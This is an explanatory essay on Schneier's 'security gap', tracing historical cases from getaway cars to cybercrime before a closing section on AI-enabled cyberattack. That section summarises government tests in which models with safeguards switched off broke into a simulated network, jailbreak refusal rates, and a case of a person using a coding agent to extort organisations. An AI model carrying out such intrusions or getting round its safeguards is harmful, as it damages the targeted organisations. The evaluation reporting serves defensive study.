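# Bruce Schneier's "security gap": why attackers adopt new technology before institutions do, and what this implies for AI

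## What the security gap is

The security gap is the period in which criminals and other rule-breakers can exploit a new technology before police, companies and governments use it or counter it effectively. The name comes from Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer who lectures at Harvard's Kennedy School. He used it in a 2012 book and in talks about the book, then defined it in a magazine essay in 2013. His examples, such as the getaway car and early Internet crime, predate today's AI.

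### The book's vocabulary

*Liars and Outliers* (Schneier, 2012) is mostly about trust. It opens with a stranger who came to Schneier's door and said he was there to unclog a drain. Schneier let him in without checking who he was, and the plumber accepted a check without a second glance. Neither tried to rob the other, though either might have gained by it. Schneier asks how a society keeps enough people cooperating for such dealings to stay ordinary. In an online interview, Newcomb, Lebkowsky and Schneier's *Bruce Schneier* (2012), he said more bluntly that every cooperative system contains parasites, and asked what stops them from destroying it.

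Schneier takes the terms "cooperate" and "defect" from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Schneier uses "cooperate" to mean acting in the group's interest and "defect" to mean acting against it for a competing interest, such as greed, loyalty to another group, or conscience.

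A defector is anyone who breaks a group's rules, whether those rules are good or bad. Thieves are defectors, but so were the people who helped slaves escape from a society that tolerated slavery. Because groups overlap, defecting from one can mean cooperating with another. A Mafioso who informs on his colleagues defects from the Mafia, but most people outside it would call that cooperation. Who counts as a defector can also change when a society does. Members of the Stasi, the East German secret police, followed their society's norms until the Berlin Wall fell, and afterwards the united Germany saw them as defectors.

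Schneier describes four "societal pressures" that limit defection: morals, reputation, institutions and security systems. In the same interview, he uses theft as an example. Most people refrain from stealing because they think it is wrong. Some hold back because of how others would react (a friend who takes a sweater won't hear from the police, but he won't be invited back). A few fear the law. The rest face door locks and burglar alarms. "Institutions" here means the organized bodies that enforce rules and provide security, such as police, regulators, banks and software makers. Schneier's security systems also include audits and forensics, which work only after the fact, and anything that helps a victim recover faster.

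These pressures control the scope of defection, or how much defectors can get away with at a given time. Schneier defines this scope by the number of defectors, the rate at which they defect, the frequency with which they do it, and the damage they do. The damage can grow even if the other three stay the same. He told his interviewers that a fishery survives a few boats taking more than their share, until driftnets let a single defector collapse the stock. The aim is not to reduce the scope of defection to zero, because he thinks a society in which everybody complies stagnates.

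Because defectors and institutions both adapt, no setting of societal pressures works for long. When counterfeiting improves, institutions issue banknotes that are harder to copy, and counterfeiters then start working on the new notes. Schneier calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. In his *Introduction to the Second Edition*, written for an earlier book on computer security, Schneier says security is getting worse because systems grow more complex, and so less secure, faster than security products improve. The security gap adds a difference in speed to the Red Queen effect, because defectors adapt sooner than institutions do. On Schneier's *Figures* page, which reproduces the book's diagrams, "Societal Pressure Red Queen Effect" comes directly before the last diagram, Figure 15,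 "The Security Gap."

### A definition with four dates

Schneier defines the security gap in *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, which *The Atlantic* published in October 2013. He first describes criminals who took to Internet commerce at once while police needed a decade to catch up, and dissidents who organized on social media before the regimes they opposed had learned to use it. "This delay is what I call a 'security gap,'" he writes. A few lines later, he describes it as the period before slow institutions "can make better use" of the technology. The word "better" implies that a police force doesn't close the gap just by adopting a technology such as e-mail.

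Schneier doesn't say exactly when such a delay starts or stops. Four dates make the idea definite enough to test, though he never sets them out himself:

1. A technology becomes available.
2. Defectors begin to use it.
3. Institutions respond.
4. The harm falls.

On this reading, the gap runs from the day defectors begin abusing a technology to the day the harm declines. Counting from when the technology becomes available would include years when nobody was abusing it, and stopping at the response would treat buying equipment as if it had already reduced the harm. Schneier's own account of the causes fits a gap that lasts until the harm declines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2012* (2012), a report on one of his talks, he blamed both the defenders' longer procurement cycle and the police's lack of training in computer crime. Slow procurement delays the response, and poor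 training can delay the results even after the equipment has arrived.

How far must the harm fall? Not to zero, on Schneier's model, only to a level that society will put up with. But that level moves. In the 2013 essay Schneier argues that a society tolerates some rate of crime and that the tolerable rate drops as technology makes each criminal more powerful. Suppose, then, that police bring the number of thieves back to what it was before some invention, while each thief can now rob a hundred times as many people. The gap is still open. (The dates also leave causes unsettled, because harm can fall when thieves simply move on to something more profitable.)

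Schneier uses "security gap" for two things. One is the gap for a single technology, which can close, as he thinks it did when police caught up with the first Internet criminals. The other is the gap for society as a whole, which he says will always exist as long as technology keeps advancing. Both can be true if new gaps open before the old ones close. If each gap lasted ten years and an exploitable innovation came along only every twenty, society would have ten years without a gap in between. Whether there is always a gap therefore depends on how often such innovations appear as well as how slowly institutions adapt.

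Schneier has a second reason for thinking the gap is permanent. People with enough technical skill to run their own mail servers or use encryption well can stay ahead of institutions, even after those institutions have caught up with everyone else.

None of this is unique to the Internet. Quartz's *How to understand "The battle for power on the internet"*, a reply to the essay, notes that the steady advance of technology has always created such a gap. The claim that the gap is growing would be new.

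### Does faster change mean a greater gap?

In his 2013 essay, Schneier argues that the security gap is growing. He reasons that more innovations to exploit will mean more damage, because society cannot keep up with the people exploiting all of them. The world now has more technology than ever and a faster rate of change, so the gap should be greater than ever. He restates this as "an increasing time period" in which the nimble can use new technologies before institutions make better use of them.

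Those are not the same claim in other words. Take some invented numbers. Let every gap last 10 years, and let one exploitable innovation appear every five years. At any time, once the process has settled down, 2 gaps are open. Now let one innovation appear every year. There are 10 open gaps. The rule is simple multiplication (queueing theorists know it as Little's law):

gaps open at once = new gaps per year × years each gap lasts

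Society in the second case has five times as many open gaps and, if all are equally harmful, five times the damage each year, but each gap lasts no longer than before. The first half of Schneier's argument still holds, but the "increasing time period" does not follow.

Faster change makes gaps longer only under a further assumption, most obviously that institutions become overloaded. Suppose they can work on only one gap at a time, in order of arrival, and need two years for each. With one innovation every five years, they keep up, and every gap lasts two years. With one a year, they fall steadily behind, and each gap lasts longer than the one before. After 20 years they have closed ten gaps and ten remain, so they can't start on the next one for another 20 years, and it stays open for 22.

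Whether institutions behave like that is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between police forces and software makers. Schneier comes close to supplying the missing premise in *Technological Advances*, the book's chapter on the subject, where he says that the growing scale of society makes its whole system of pressures less flexible and adaptable. But by scale he means more people and more complexity, which would lengthen gaps even if invention slowed down. There are also reasons to expect the opposite, since one good response may close several gaps together, and a technology may fall out of use before anyone has countered it, ending its gap early.

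Schneier may never have needed the claim about time. *Book Review*, a review of *Liars and Outliers* that he reproduces on his website, describes the worry in that chapter as a growing imbalance. If technology changes too fast, attackers will out-innovate society by an ever wider margin. This could happen even if each delay stayed the same length as before.

### Neighboring ideas

Schneier's earlier work on software offers a better measure of "greater." In his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2000) coined the phrase "window of exposure." The window opens with a vulnerability, a flaw that can be used to break a program's security, and lasts until users have installed a patch that removes the flaw. A year later, Schneier (2001) drew the window as a curve of danger over time, with the area under the curve as the window's size. Danger rises when somebody discovers the flaw and rises again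 as the news spreads. It jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes an exploit, an automatic tool that lets even unskilled people use the vulnerability. It drops once the developer issues a patch, but never to zero, because many computers go without the patch.

If the gap is measured as damage added up over time, a society with ten open gaps has a larger total gap than one with two, even if no single delay gets longer. This seems to be the most charitable reading of the 2013 essay.

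The window of exposure still differs from the security gap. It applies to one flaw in one product, and that product may be a program everyone has used for twenty years, so no new technology need be involved. The delay between a patch's release and its installation is even narrower, covering only the last part of the window. This delay shows why the four dates separate the response from the fall in harm, because issuing a patch is a response but protects only people who have installed it.

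The offense-defense balance is easy to confuse with the gap, partly because Schneier discusses them together. The balance concerns which side gains more from a technology once both have it, while the gap concerns who gets effective use of it first. Schneier's March 2012 essay *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, adapted from the book, gives two examples in which defenders come out ahead. Radio let both police and criminals communicate at a distance, and he judges that the police gained more. Fingerprinting helped the police identify suspects and, he says, gave criminals nothing, though readers objected in the comments that a criminal can plant someone else's print. A technology might favor defenders in the end, as radio did, but still leave them worse off for some years first. Attackers might also gain more from a new weapon even if both sides master it at the same time and no gap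 opens.

Schneier's (2013) claim about the security gap, in *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, is that attackers generally benefit from new technology before defenders do. He also says that destroying things is easier than protecting them, and that a single attacker can do more damage as technology advances. Those two problems would remain even if institutions adopted every invention the moment it appeared, so evidence for them is not evidence for the gap, or vice versa.

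Legal scholars use a related term, the "pacing problem," for the tendency of law to trail behind technology. An outdated law can prolong a security gap, but law is only one of four societal pressures, and a gap can persist even when the laws are good. Robbing people was already illegal when thieves moved online, and Schneier says the police lacked people who understood the Internet. A pacing problem can also exist without a security gap, as when an old rule blocks a harmless new product and nobody is defecting.

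### Dissidents in the gap

The term "defector" implies no moral judgment, so neither does the security gap. *The Quick vs. the Strong* (2017) lists hackers, dissidents, marginalized groups and criminals together as the first to benefit from a new technology. The 2013 essay describes how Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organize, and how the government later used it to find dissidents to arrest. According to a review of *Liars & Outliers* in *IEEE Spectrum*, if Muammar Gaddafi's security forces in Libya had been able to trace every Twitter message from a phone, they would have arrested his opponents after the first one.

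Closing a gap is therefore not always an improvement, and the same tools often work against whoever is exploiting the gap. A system that identifies a swindler from a phone signal can identify the organizer of a protest just as well. In 2013 Schneier suggested that institutions submit to oversight, and that transparency on both sides would also let the public tell political dissidents from criminal organizations. Oversight of institutions is sensible, but dissidents under a government like Syria's survive by hiding from it, so transparency is a lot to ask of them.

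For the same reason, the date on which "the harm falls" depends on whose harm one counts. The Syrian government could have dated the end of its gap from the arrests, which is when the harm began for the people it arrested.

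## Why attackers move first, and whether institutions catch up

Schneier gives two reasons for the attackers' lead. An attacker can adopt a technology without first getting many people to agree, as an institution must. An attacker also needs to find only one weakness, while a defender must cover them all. He also thinks attackers can lose their lead, because institutions have more power for a technology to magnify once they adopt it.

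### One robber, one car

Schneier's main historical example is a bank robber at the end of the horse-and-buggy era. The robber drives off in his new car. The town's police, in his account, must decide that they need a car, find the money, choose a model, buy it, and work out training and policies for it. If only one town does all this, the robber can move to the next. The robber's advantage therefore lasts until most police forces have adopted cars, which may take much longer than it takes the first one.

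The idea is a century older than his essay. A writer in The Spectator (1912), a British weekly, claimed that science always keeps the intelligent criminal a little ahead of the police, though never for long. The writer was responding to the Bonnot gang, French anarchists who seem to have been the first to rob banks using cars.

On December 21, 1911, members of the gang robbed a bank employee in the rue Ordener in Paris and escaped in a stolen car, as Goulet (2018) recounts in a review of a history of the gang. On March 25, 1912, they shot a driver to get another car, drove it to Chantilly and killed two bank clerks there. The Republican Guard, the military force that helped the Paris police keep order, had hundreds of horses and, from 1907, bicycles, according to Lopez (2024), in *Omnipresence de la garde republicaine a la Belle Epoque*. France had also created twelve regional "mobile" police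 brigades in December 1907, as López (2023) notes, so its police were adapting too.

The gang lasted less than five months, and police and soldiers defeated it by force of numbers rather than by driving faster. A detective following up a clue at a shop in Ivry came upon Jules Bonnot by chance, and Bonnot shot him dead and escaped. Four days later, police and troops surrounded Bonnot in a garage and blew it up with dynamite. In May, some fifty armed detectives and four hundred gendarmes and soldiers besieged two more members of the gang in a suburban house.

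Stopping the first gang to exploit cars did not close the security gap. The Spectator's writer expected a special police corps with swift cars to deal with the next such gang. But the Auckland Star's *Motor Bandits* (1919) reports that in the summer of 1919, motor bandits in Paris shot their way out of a police ambush and fatally wounded two gendarmes.

American police bought a motor vehicle before the Bonnot gang stole one. The police of Akron, Ohio, had an electric wagon in 1899, which they first used to pick up a drunk person. Its top speed was 18 miles per hour, too slow for chasing anybody. *Once upon a time on patrol* (2009), a timeline of American policing, dates the widespread use of cars by police to the 1930s.

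Cars were also of limited use until headquarters could tell their drivers where to go. *The Dragnet* (Cohen, 2013) describes how Detroit's police commissioner, William Rutledge, began experimenting with car radio in 1921. Rutledge was convinced that the car had given criminals an advantage in speed. But the station's license required it to broadcast entertainment between police calls, which kept the police band busy. Rutledge closed the station in 1927 and then tried again. Regular service began on April 7, 1928, after seven years of experiments, according to the commemorative plaque reproduced in *Police Radio* (KB6NU, 2018). Even then, officers could hear headquarters but couldn't answer. *'Cruiser Number 1. Report'* (Crider, 1933) still described two-way equipment as newly developed. By 1937 about two thousand American police agencies were using radio.

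Detroit is good evidence for Schneier, since its police had to broadcast entertainment in order to use radio, while bank robbers faced no such condition on using cars. But it supports a narrower claim than "criminals adopt first." Police in one city had a motor vehicle early, but getting cars, radios and procedures to work together in many cities took decades. The length of the gap can't be measured from these records, because none of them give the date when the harm from getaway cars fell. Counting from 1911 to the 1930s would give about twenty years, but it would combine French robberies with American policing.

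### A decade behind on Internet crime

Schneier's other main case is CardersMarket and DarkMarket, websites where criminals traded stolen payment-card data. He says the police took a decade to catch up partly because cities could not replace their old detectives.

That decade is hard to check because Schneier names no police unit, arrest or fall in losses that would mark its end, and its start is also unclear. In 2012 he wrote that these sites and the crime groups around them appeared within a decade or so of the Internet's commercialization. A year later he wrote that cybercriminals emerged as soon as commerce did. If the organized groups took years to form, some of the decade the police lost had passed before those groups existed.

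It is also unclear whether the police caught up. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 Light Blue Touchpaper post about a large study of cybercrime, reported that most cybercriminals still operated with impunity. Schneier acknowledged in 2013 that cybercrime was still pervasive even as the police grew savvier.

Schneier says, without dwelling on it, that the Mafia did not move online at once and that new criminals did instead. So an established criminal organization can be slow to adapt, just as a police force can. Defectors as a whole still adapt quickly, because none of them needs the others' agreement and one success is enough.

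Attackers can move first as a group even if most of them are less adaptable than the institutions they face. Suppose each of 1,000 thieves has a 1% chance of adopting a new tool this year, and the local police force has a 20% chance. By the end of the year, about ten thieves will probably have the tool, and the police probably won't.

### One weakness is enough

Schneier says defenders are in what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called "the position of the interior." They have to stop every attack, while an attacker has to find only one that works. If a building has 20 outside doors, and the staff forget to lock each door one night in twenty, independently of the others, all 20 are locked on only about 36% of nights. More complicated systems have more places to attack. Schneier adds that attackers get to try each new attack first. Society then responds, as airports did when they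 began scanning shoes after a man tried to blow up a plane with a bomb in his shoe.

Closing the easiest way in can do a lot of good even if harder ways stay open, because some openings are often less useful to an attacker than others. This argument assumes they are all equally useful.

Car theft provides the best-measured example. An engine immobilizer is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its key, which defeats hot-wiring. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring one in every new passenger car sold from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the rule as a natural experiment. Because the device became standard in different models in different years, between 1995 and 1998, they could separate its effect from those of age, year of manufacture and the general trend in theft. This was necessary because cars with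 the device were newer than cars without it, and a car's age affects its risk of theft. They studied 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and calculated each model's theft rate at each age in each calendar year, which gave 3,597 observations.

Fitting immobilizers as standard cut a car's risk of theft by 72%. Some thieves turned to older cars instead, and the theft rate for those rose by about 26%, though this estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted one figure from the other to get a net reduction of 46%. In the published version of their study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), they put the net reduction at 40%. They also calculate that preventing one theft requires fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, a total of 1,700 euros.

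Thieves could still steal the key from a changing room or the owner's home, or haul the car away on a flatbed truck. But these methods took more time, effort and risk, so theft fell by two-fifths. Defenders can therefore reduce harm a great deal without covering every weakness, at least when attackers are after money and can be put off by added difficulty. This may not hold for an attacker set on one particular target.

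This is close to a measured case of a security gap closing, but hot-wiring wasn't a new technology. Van Ours and Vollaard also attribute the early-1990s surge in car theft partly to the fall of the Iron Curtain. The improvement wasn't permanent either, because after some ten years thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. IEEE Spectrum's *Security Researchers Crack Popular Anti-Theft Protection for Cars* describes how researchers used a laptop to break the weak keys of one widely used immobilizer, in some cases within minutes. Still, reprogramming a car takes knowledge and preparation that a joyrider is unlikely to have.

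### What Schneier's exceptions share

Schneier grants that some technologies help defenders immediately and attackers not at all, such as fingerprinting, car immobilizers, house alarms and computer authentication. Radio is a milder exception because it helps both police and criminals, but helps police more.

The list is less reliable than it looks. Van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that burglar alarms reduce burglary independently of other factors. The word "immediately" is wrong for immobilizers. They came onto the market around 1990, and twenty years later almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, but only about a third of American cars did. Detroit took seven years to put police radio to use. These inventions may favor defenders once both sides have them (the offense-defense balance), but defenders can still be slow to adopt them.

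Most of them are also more useful to people who are already organized. Police can identify someone from a crime-scene fingerprint only if they have a file of other prints to compare it with. Radio dispatch needs a fleet of cars and a headquarters to direct them, and Cohen notes that Rutledge wanted radio partly to give headquarters more control over its officers. The immobilizer spread across Europe because a regulator could require every manufacturer to fit it. In 1912 The Spectator's writer gave similar examples, which relied on telegraph networks that a fugitive couldn't build for himself. Trains helped criminals escape until telegraph messages could travel ahead of them, and wireless telegraphy led to the arrest of the murderer Crippen, who had fled by steamer.

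Schneier's exceptions suggest a rule, though he doesn't state one. Attackers should tend to lead when one person can buy a technology and use it alone, as with a car. Institutions should do better when a technology depends on records, a network or legal authority. House alarms don't fit this rule well, since any homeowner can install one. They help defenders simply because burglars have little use for them.

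### The quick and the strong

Schneier's third premise also rests on the advantage of being organized. Schneier (2013) argues that technology magnifies power in general, so the "quick" benefit first, but the "strong" have more power to magnify once they work out how to use the technology. His example is the Syrian government, which used Facebook against the dissidents who had organized on it.

People who organize on a social network leave a record of their names and contacts, which a government with police and prisons can use to arrest them. A list of government officials would not give dissidents the same power. But Schneier gives Syria a single sentence, with no dates or number of arrests. Although the order of events fits his theory, it doesn't show how many of the arrests would have happened anyway through informers, or whether the government gained more from Facebook than the dissidents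 did.

Schneier also sees a reason why the strong may not win. He says the Internet gave institutions more of what they already had, but let scattered groups coordinate for the first time. In 2017 he thought trends favored the strong, because a few companies controlled ever more of the Internet and governments were extending their laws and surveillance over it. But he expected the advantage to move in cycles, and thought newer technologies could return it to the quick in another twenty years. If either side may be ahead at any time, almost any outcome fits the theory. To predict which technologies will favor whom, it needs something like the rule about organization.

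### Stable crime and weak incentives

The 2010s were a fair test of Schneier's prediction that faster change would widen the gap. Phones replaced laptops, people moved to social networks, and companies moved their servers to the cloud. Yet Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, wrote in the economics chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* that patterns of cybercrime had been "remarkably stable" through the decade.

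Anderson and his colleagues studied the costs of cybercrime in 2012 and again in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). They found that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, was now online, much as they had guessed seven years earlier. Payment fraud had doubled but had fallen slightly as a share of the total value of payments. Some crimes had grown, such as ransomware and e-mail frauds that trick businesses into sending money to thieves, while others had shrunk, including the copying of software, music and films.

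These findings are evidence against a rapidly growing gap in that decade, but a gap could still have existed, because crime would also look stable if new gaps opened about as fast as old ones closed. Although cybercrime was stable, it still made up half of all property crime.

Anderson attributes poor security mainly to poor incentives rather than slowness. He argues that trouble is likely when a break-in harms someone other than the people responsible for preventing it. Someone who connects an insecure computer to the Internet doesn't bear all the resulting harm, much as a driver doesn't bear all the harm from the car's exhaust. If he is right, institutions may know what to do but have too little reason to do it, in which case waiting for them to catch up won't help.

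The adoption of car immobilizers offers a rough way to tell whether institutions are slow or indifferent. Similar devices went on sale in Europe and the United States at about the same time. Once the European Union required them, manufacturers had less than three years to comply, and many had already started. The share of new cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998 in the Netherlands, but rose slowly in the United States. Engineering can't explain most of that difference. The comparison covers only two countries, which differ in other ways, but it suggests that part of what Schneier attributes to bureaucracy is a problem of incentives. Detroit's police, by contrast, had a strong incentive to use radio and still needed seven years.

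### When catching up comes too late

Society has so far survived attacks long enough to respond to them, but in *When Technology Overtakes Security* (2013), Schneier doubts that this will last. Most security works after the fact. For example, we let people own baseball bats and arrest those who use them in a riot, which is reasonable only as long as society can tolerate a riot. Schneier thinks technology will eventually let a hobbyist set off a nuclear weapon or print a lethal virus, and if one attack can destroy a society, nobody will be left to learn from it.

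His argument depends on how many people have such a capability. Let *p* be the chance that a capable person carries out such an attack in a given year, and *n* the number of capable people. If everyone has the same chance and acts independently, then:

chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one capable person carries out an attack in a given year, is one in a billion. The yearly risk of an attack is then about one in a million with a thousand capable people, and about one in a thousand with a million. With a billion, it is about 63%, and an attack within ten years is almost certain. The risk rises in this example because the technology has become cheap enough for more people to use, not because anyone has become more malicious.

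When individual chances are tiny, the total risk depends almost entirely on their sum, so assuming that they are equal makes little difference. A few dangerous people among many harmless ones pose about the same risk as a uniform group with the same average chance. It is harder to know whether that average stays the same as the technology spreads. The first thousand people might be specialists with careers to lose, and the next million might include more people with nothing to lose, or mostly people who would never think of using it for an attack. People's chances may also depend on what others do. If attackers copy one another, attacks will cluster, so more years will pass without one, even if the average number stays the same. A crackdown after a failed attempt might lower everyone's chance.

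Faster institutions would help less here than they did against getaway cars. If the yearly risk of disaster is 63%, cutting the gap from ten years to one still leaves disaster more likely than not, so defenses would have to be ready before the capability spread.

Governments try to prevent attacks through surveillance and by restricting explosives, munitions and biological agents. Schneier expects much more of this as people grow more afraid. He thinks such measures work better against amateurs than professionals, and that they will eventually fail because no security is perfect. But his own argument about numbers implies that they are more useful than he suggests, since a restriction that keeps the number of people capable of an attack at a thousand instead of a billion greatly reduces the risk while it lasts.

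Schneier's preferred answer is resilience, which means building systems that can help a society survive devastating attacks, even though it doesn't make those attacks less likely. He points out that the United States survived the destruction of New Orleans by Hurricane Katrina, and that more Americans die in car crashes each month than died in the attacks of September 11, 2001. But after Katrina the rest of the country was intact and could send help, while an engineered virus might leave no region able to do so. Schneier admits that it is hard to see how resilience can do more than gain time, because nobody yet knows how to adapt any defense, including resilience, fast enough.

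## AI-enabled cyberattack

Schneier is more hopeful about software security than about hobbyists with nuclear weapons. He expects AI to help attackers first but eventually help defenders more, as the car did in his getaway car story. The record so far is more mixed, because in 2026 some defenders had the best AI model before attackers did.

### Schneier's forecast

In the spring of 2026, Schneier published three essays on AI and software flaws, two of them responding to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced that April. Anthropic said it would give Mythos only to selected companies, to scan and fix their own software, because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier says that finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, so he expects more danger in the short term. In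 the long term, he expects defenders to have the advantage, as AI learns to write more secure software and checks it before release. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and has fixed them, so attackers can't exploit them in updated copies.

He is less certain in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, written with Barath Raghavan. There the advantage goes to the defense "eventually, probably," perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, about programs that AI writes on demand and users may soon delete, lists five unknowns:

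1. how well AI finds flaws in commercial programs whose source code is secret
2. how much better AI will get at writing secure code
3. how quickly AI can produce reliable patches, and customers install them
4. how plentiful and how subtle the remaining flaws are, and how well attackers coordinate
5. whether attackers can manipulate the AI systems that do the defending

Schneier thinks the fifth problem may never be solved. The second matters most for new software, but even perfect new code would not fix the old programs people still use.

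Schneier doesn't use the term "security gap" in any of these essays. He writes of a "window" for attackers and a "time lag" before customers install a patch, so applying his older idea here is an inference. The idea describes the order of events, in which attackers gain an advantage first, better than it explains the cause. In the older example, the bank robber was ahead because the police were slow to get a car. With AI, both sides can start using the technology on the same day, and the defender still falls behind if repairing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it.

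### Flaws that stay open

Schneier and Raghavan sort systems by how easy they are to patch and how easy it is to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Phones, web browsers and the major Internet services are easy to patch and easy to check. Household gadgets and industrial equipment are much harder to patch, because their owners rarely update them or can't. In a cloud system with thousands of interacting parts, it can be hard to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

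Even when a patch exists, large organizations often delay installing it until they have tested it, because it can break the system it is meant to protect.

The slowest systems can account for nearly all the danger. Suppose that 90% of the owners of some device install a patch after one week, and the other 10% never do and keep the device for ten years, or 520 weeks. The average device is then exposed for:

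0.9 × 1 week + 0.1 × 520 weeks = 52.9 weeks

More than 98% of that average comes from owners who never patch. If AI cut the other owners' delay from a week to a day, the average would fall only to about 52.1 weeks. These figures are invented, and a week of exposure matters more for a bank than for a refrigerator. Faster patching doesn't help owners who never patch. For their devices, Schneier and Raghavan recommend restrictive firewalls that someone does keep up to date, so that a thermostat or an industrial controller can't communicate freely with the Internet.

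### Why defenders hold back

An organization might hand many jobs over to AI, such as installing patches. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders can't delegate to AI as freely as attackers can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), concerns "agentic" AI, which works toward a goal over many steps without a person directing each one.

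An attack either works or it doesn't, and AI does well at tasks with such a clear measure of success. It can try, see the result and try again, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often lack such a measure, because a month without incidents may mean that a new defense works or only that nobody attacked.

Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives two of Chismon's examples: a patch that takes down a company's VPN (its private connection for remote staff) and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. Since a mistake can do as much harm as an attack, Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He says some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by a defender and one caused by an attacker.

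Chismon's post suggests judging how risky it is to automate a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He recommends starting with jobs such as having AI summarize threat reports for a human analyst. This does well on all five tests because it changes nothing on the network and the analyst can ignore a bad summary. If AI instead rewrote a hospital's firewall rules overnight, the change would reach every department and affect systems that patients depend on, which could interrupt treatment. Staff might not know in advance which programs the new rules would block. They could restore the old rules in the morning, but some patients might already have missed treatment.

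The delay that Chismon describes returns with every action, even if the organization bought its AI tools long ago. In Schneier's getaway-car story, the delay ends once the police have bought a car and trained the drivers. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists obstacles that include getting the money to replace an old server, finding a time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. A larger budget would remove the first but do little about the other two. Incentives probably add to the delay, as Anderson would expect, because a manager gets blamed the same day for approving a bad patch but may never suffer for postponing a good one.

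Chismon's argument is weaker for companies that make software. They can try an attack on a test copy, write a patch, and check whether the attack still works, all without putting live systems at risk. Schneier and Raghavan want AI agents to run such tests repeatedly. AI should therefore help companies write patches faster before it helps users install them faster.

### A test of what AI can do

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published the clearest evidence of what attackers might gain from AI. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model could break into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, by itself. The network's design had been through a security review, and it had no deliberately planted way in.

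OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

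The models had an easier task than a criminal would have. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make public versions refuse such work, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of monitoring may matter a lot, since the NCSC finds that today's AI attack tools are easy to detect.

Another evaluator, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite."

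All of this is evidence of capability, not criminal use. It bears on only the first of the four dates that define a security gap, the date when the technology becomes available. Even that date is uncertain for criminals, who would need a comparable model that doesn't refuse to help them.

### A head start for defenders

At least while a few companies control a technology, they can decide who adopts it first. Anthropic ran Mythos on its own computers and chose who could use it, so it could try to give defenders access before attackers. Nobody could do this with the first cars, which bank robbers could get while the police were still learning to drive.

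Mythos was ahead of publicly available models for about six weeks at most. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and by mid-May Schneier had pointed out that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, comparable. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on a set of expert-level security tasks and Mythos 68.6%. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10, which is too few attempts to show which is better. Schneier also suspects that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a general release and presented the restriction as a virtue. If he is right, defenders can't count on a head start from the next company, which may have enough computing power to release its model widely.

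Criminals can't freely use everything a publicly released model can do, because safeguards block some requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of "jailbreaks," or attempts to get around a model's safeguards against cyberattack, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much protection this gives is unclear. Someone can rephrase a refused request, but an attack may need many requests to succeed, and OpenAI watches for accounts that keep trying. Such safeguards do little to restrict models that people run on their own computers. Schneier expects those models to make monitoring by AI companies increasingly irrelevant.

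A six-week head start may be enough for a browser, since Schneier says software makers can patch their systems in days, and browsers largely update themselves. It helps very little at a factory that updates its equipment once a year. A single head start also doesn't protect a company permanently, since the company could fix every flaw that GPT-5.6 Sol was able to find and still be vulnerable to GPT-6 Astra.

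### The attacks so far

Criminals were using AI agents well before Mythos. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. One person used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from 17 organizations over about three months and demand ransoms, some above half a million dollars. The second of the four dates, when defectors begin to use the technology, is therefore mid-2025 at the latest.

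In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation on November 3, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). By then, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and Linux developers had patched more than a thousand in the operating system's core in one month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that a rise in attacks might be coming.

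Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no count, so the number may have gone from ten to twenty or from one thousand to two thousand. The total number of attacks may not have risen, because criminals who would have attacked anyway may now be using AI. The victims reportedly include the European Commission, which suffered a breach in October.

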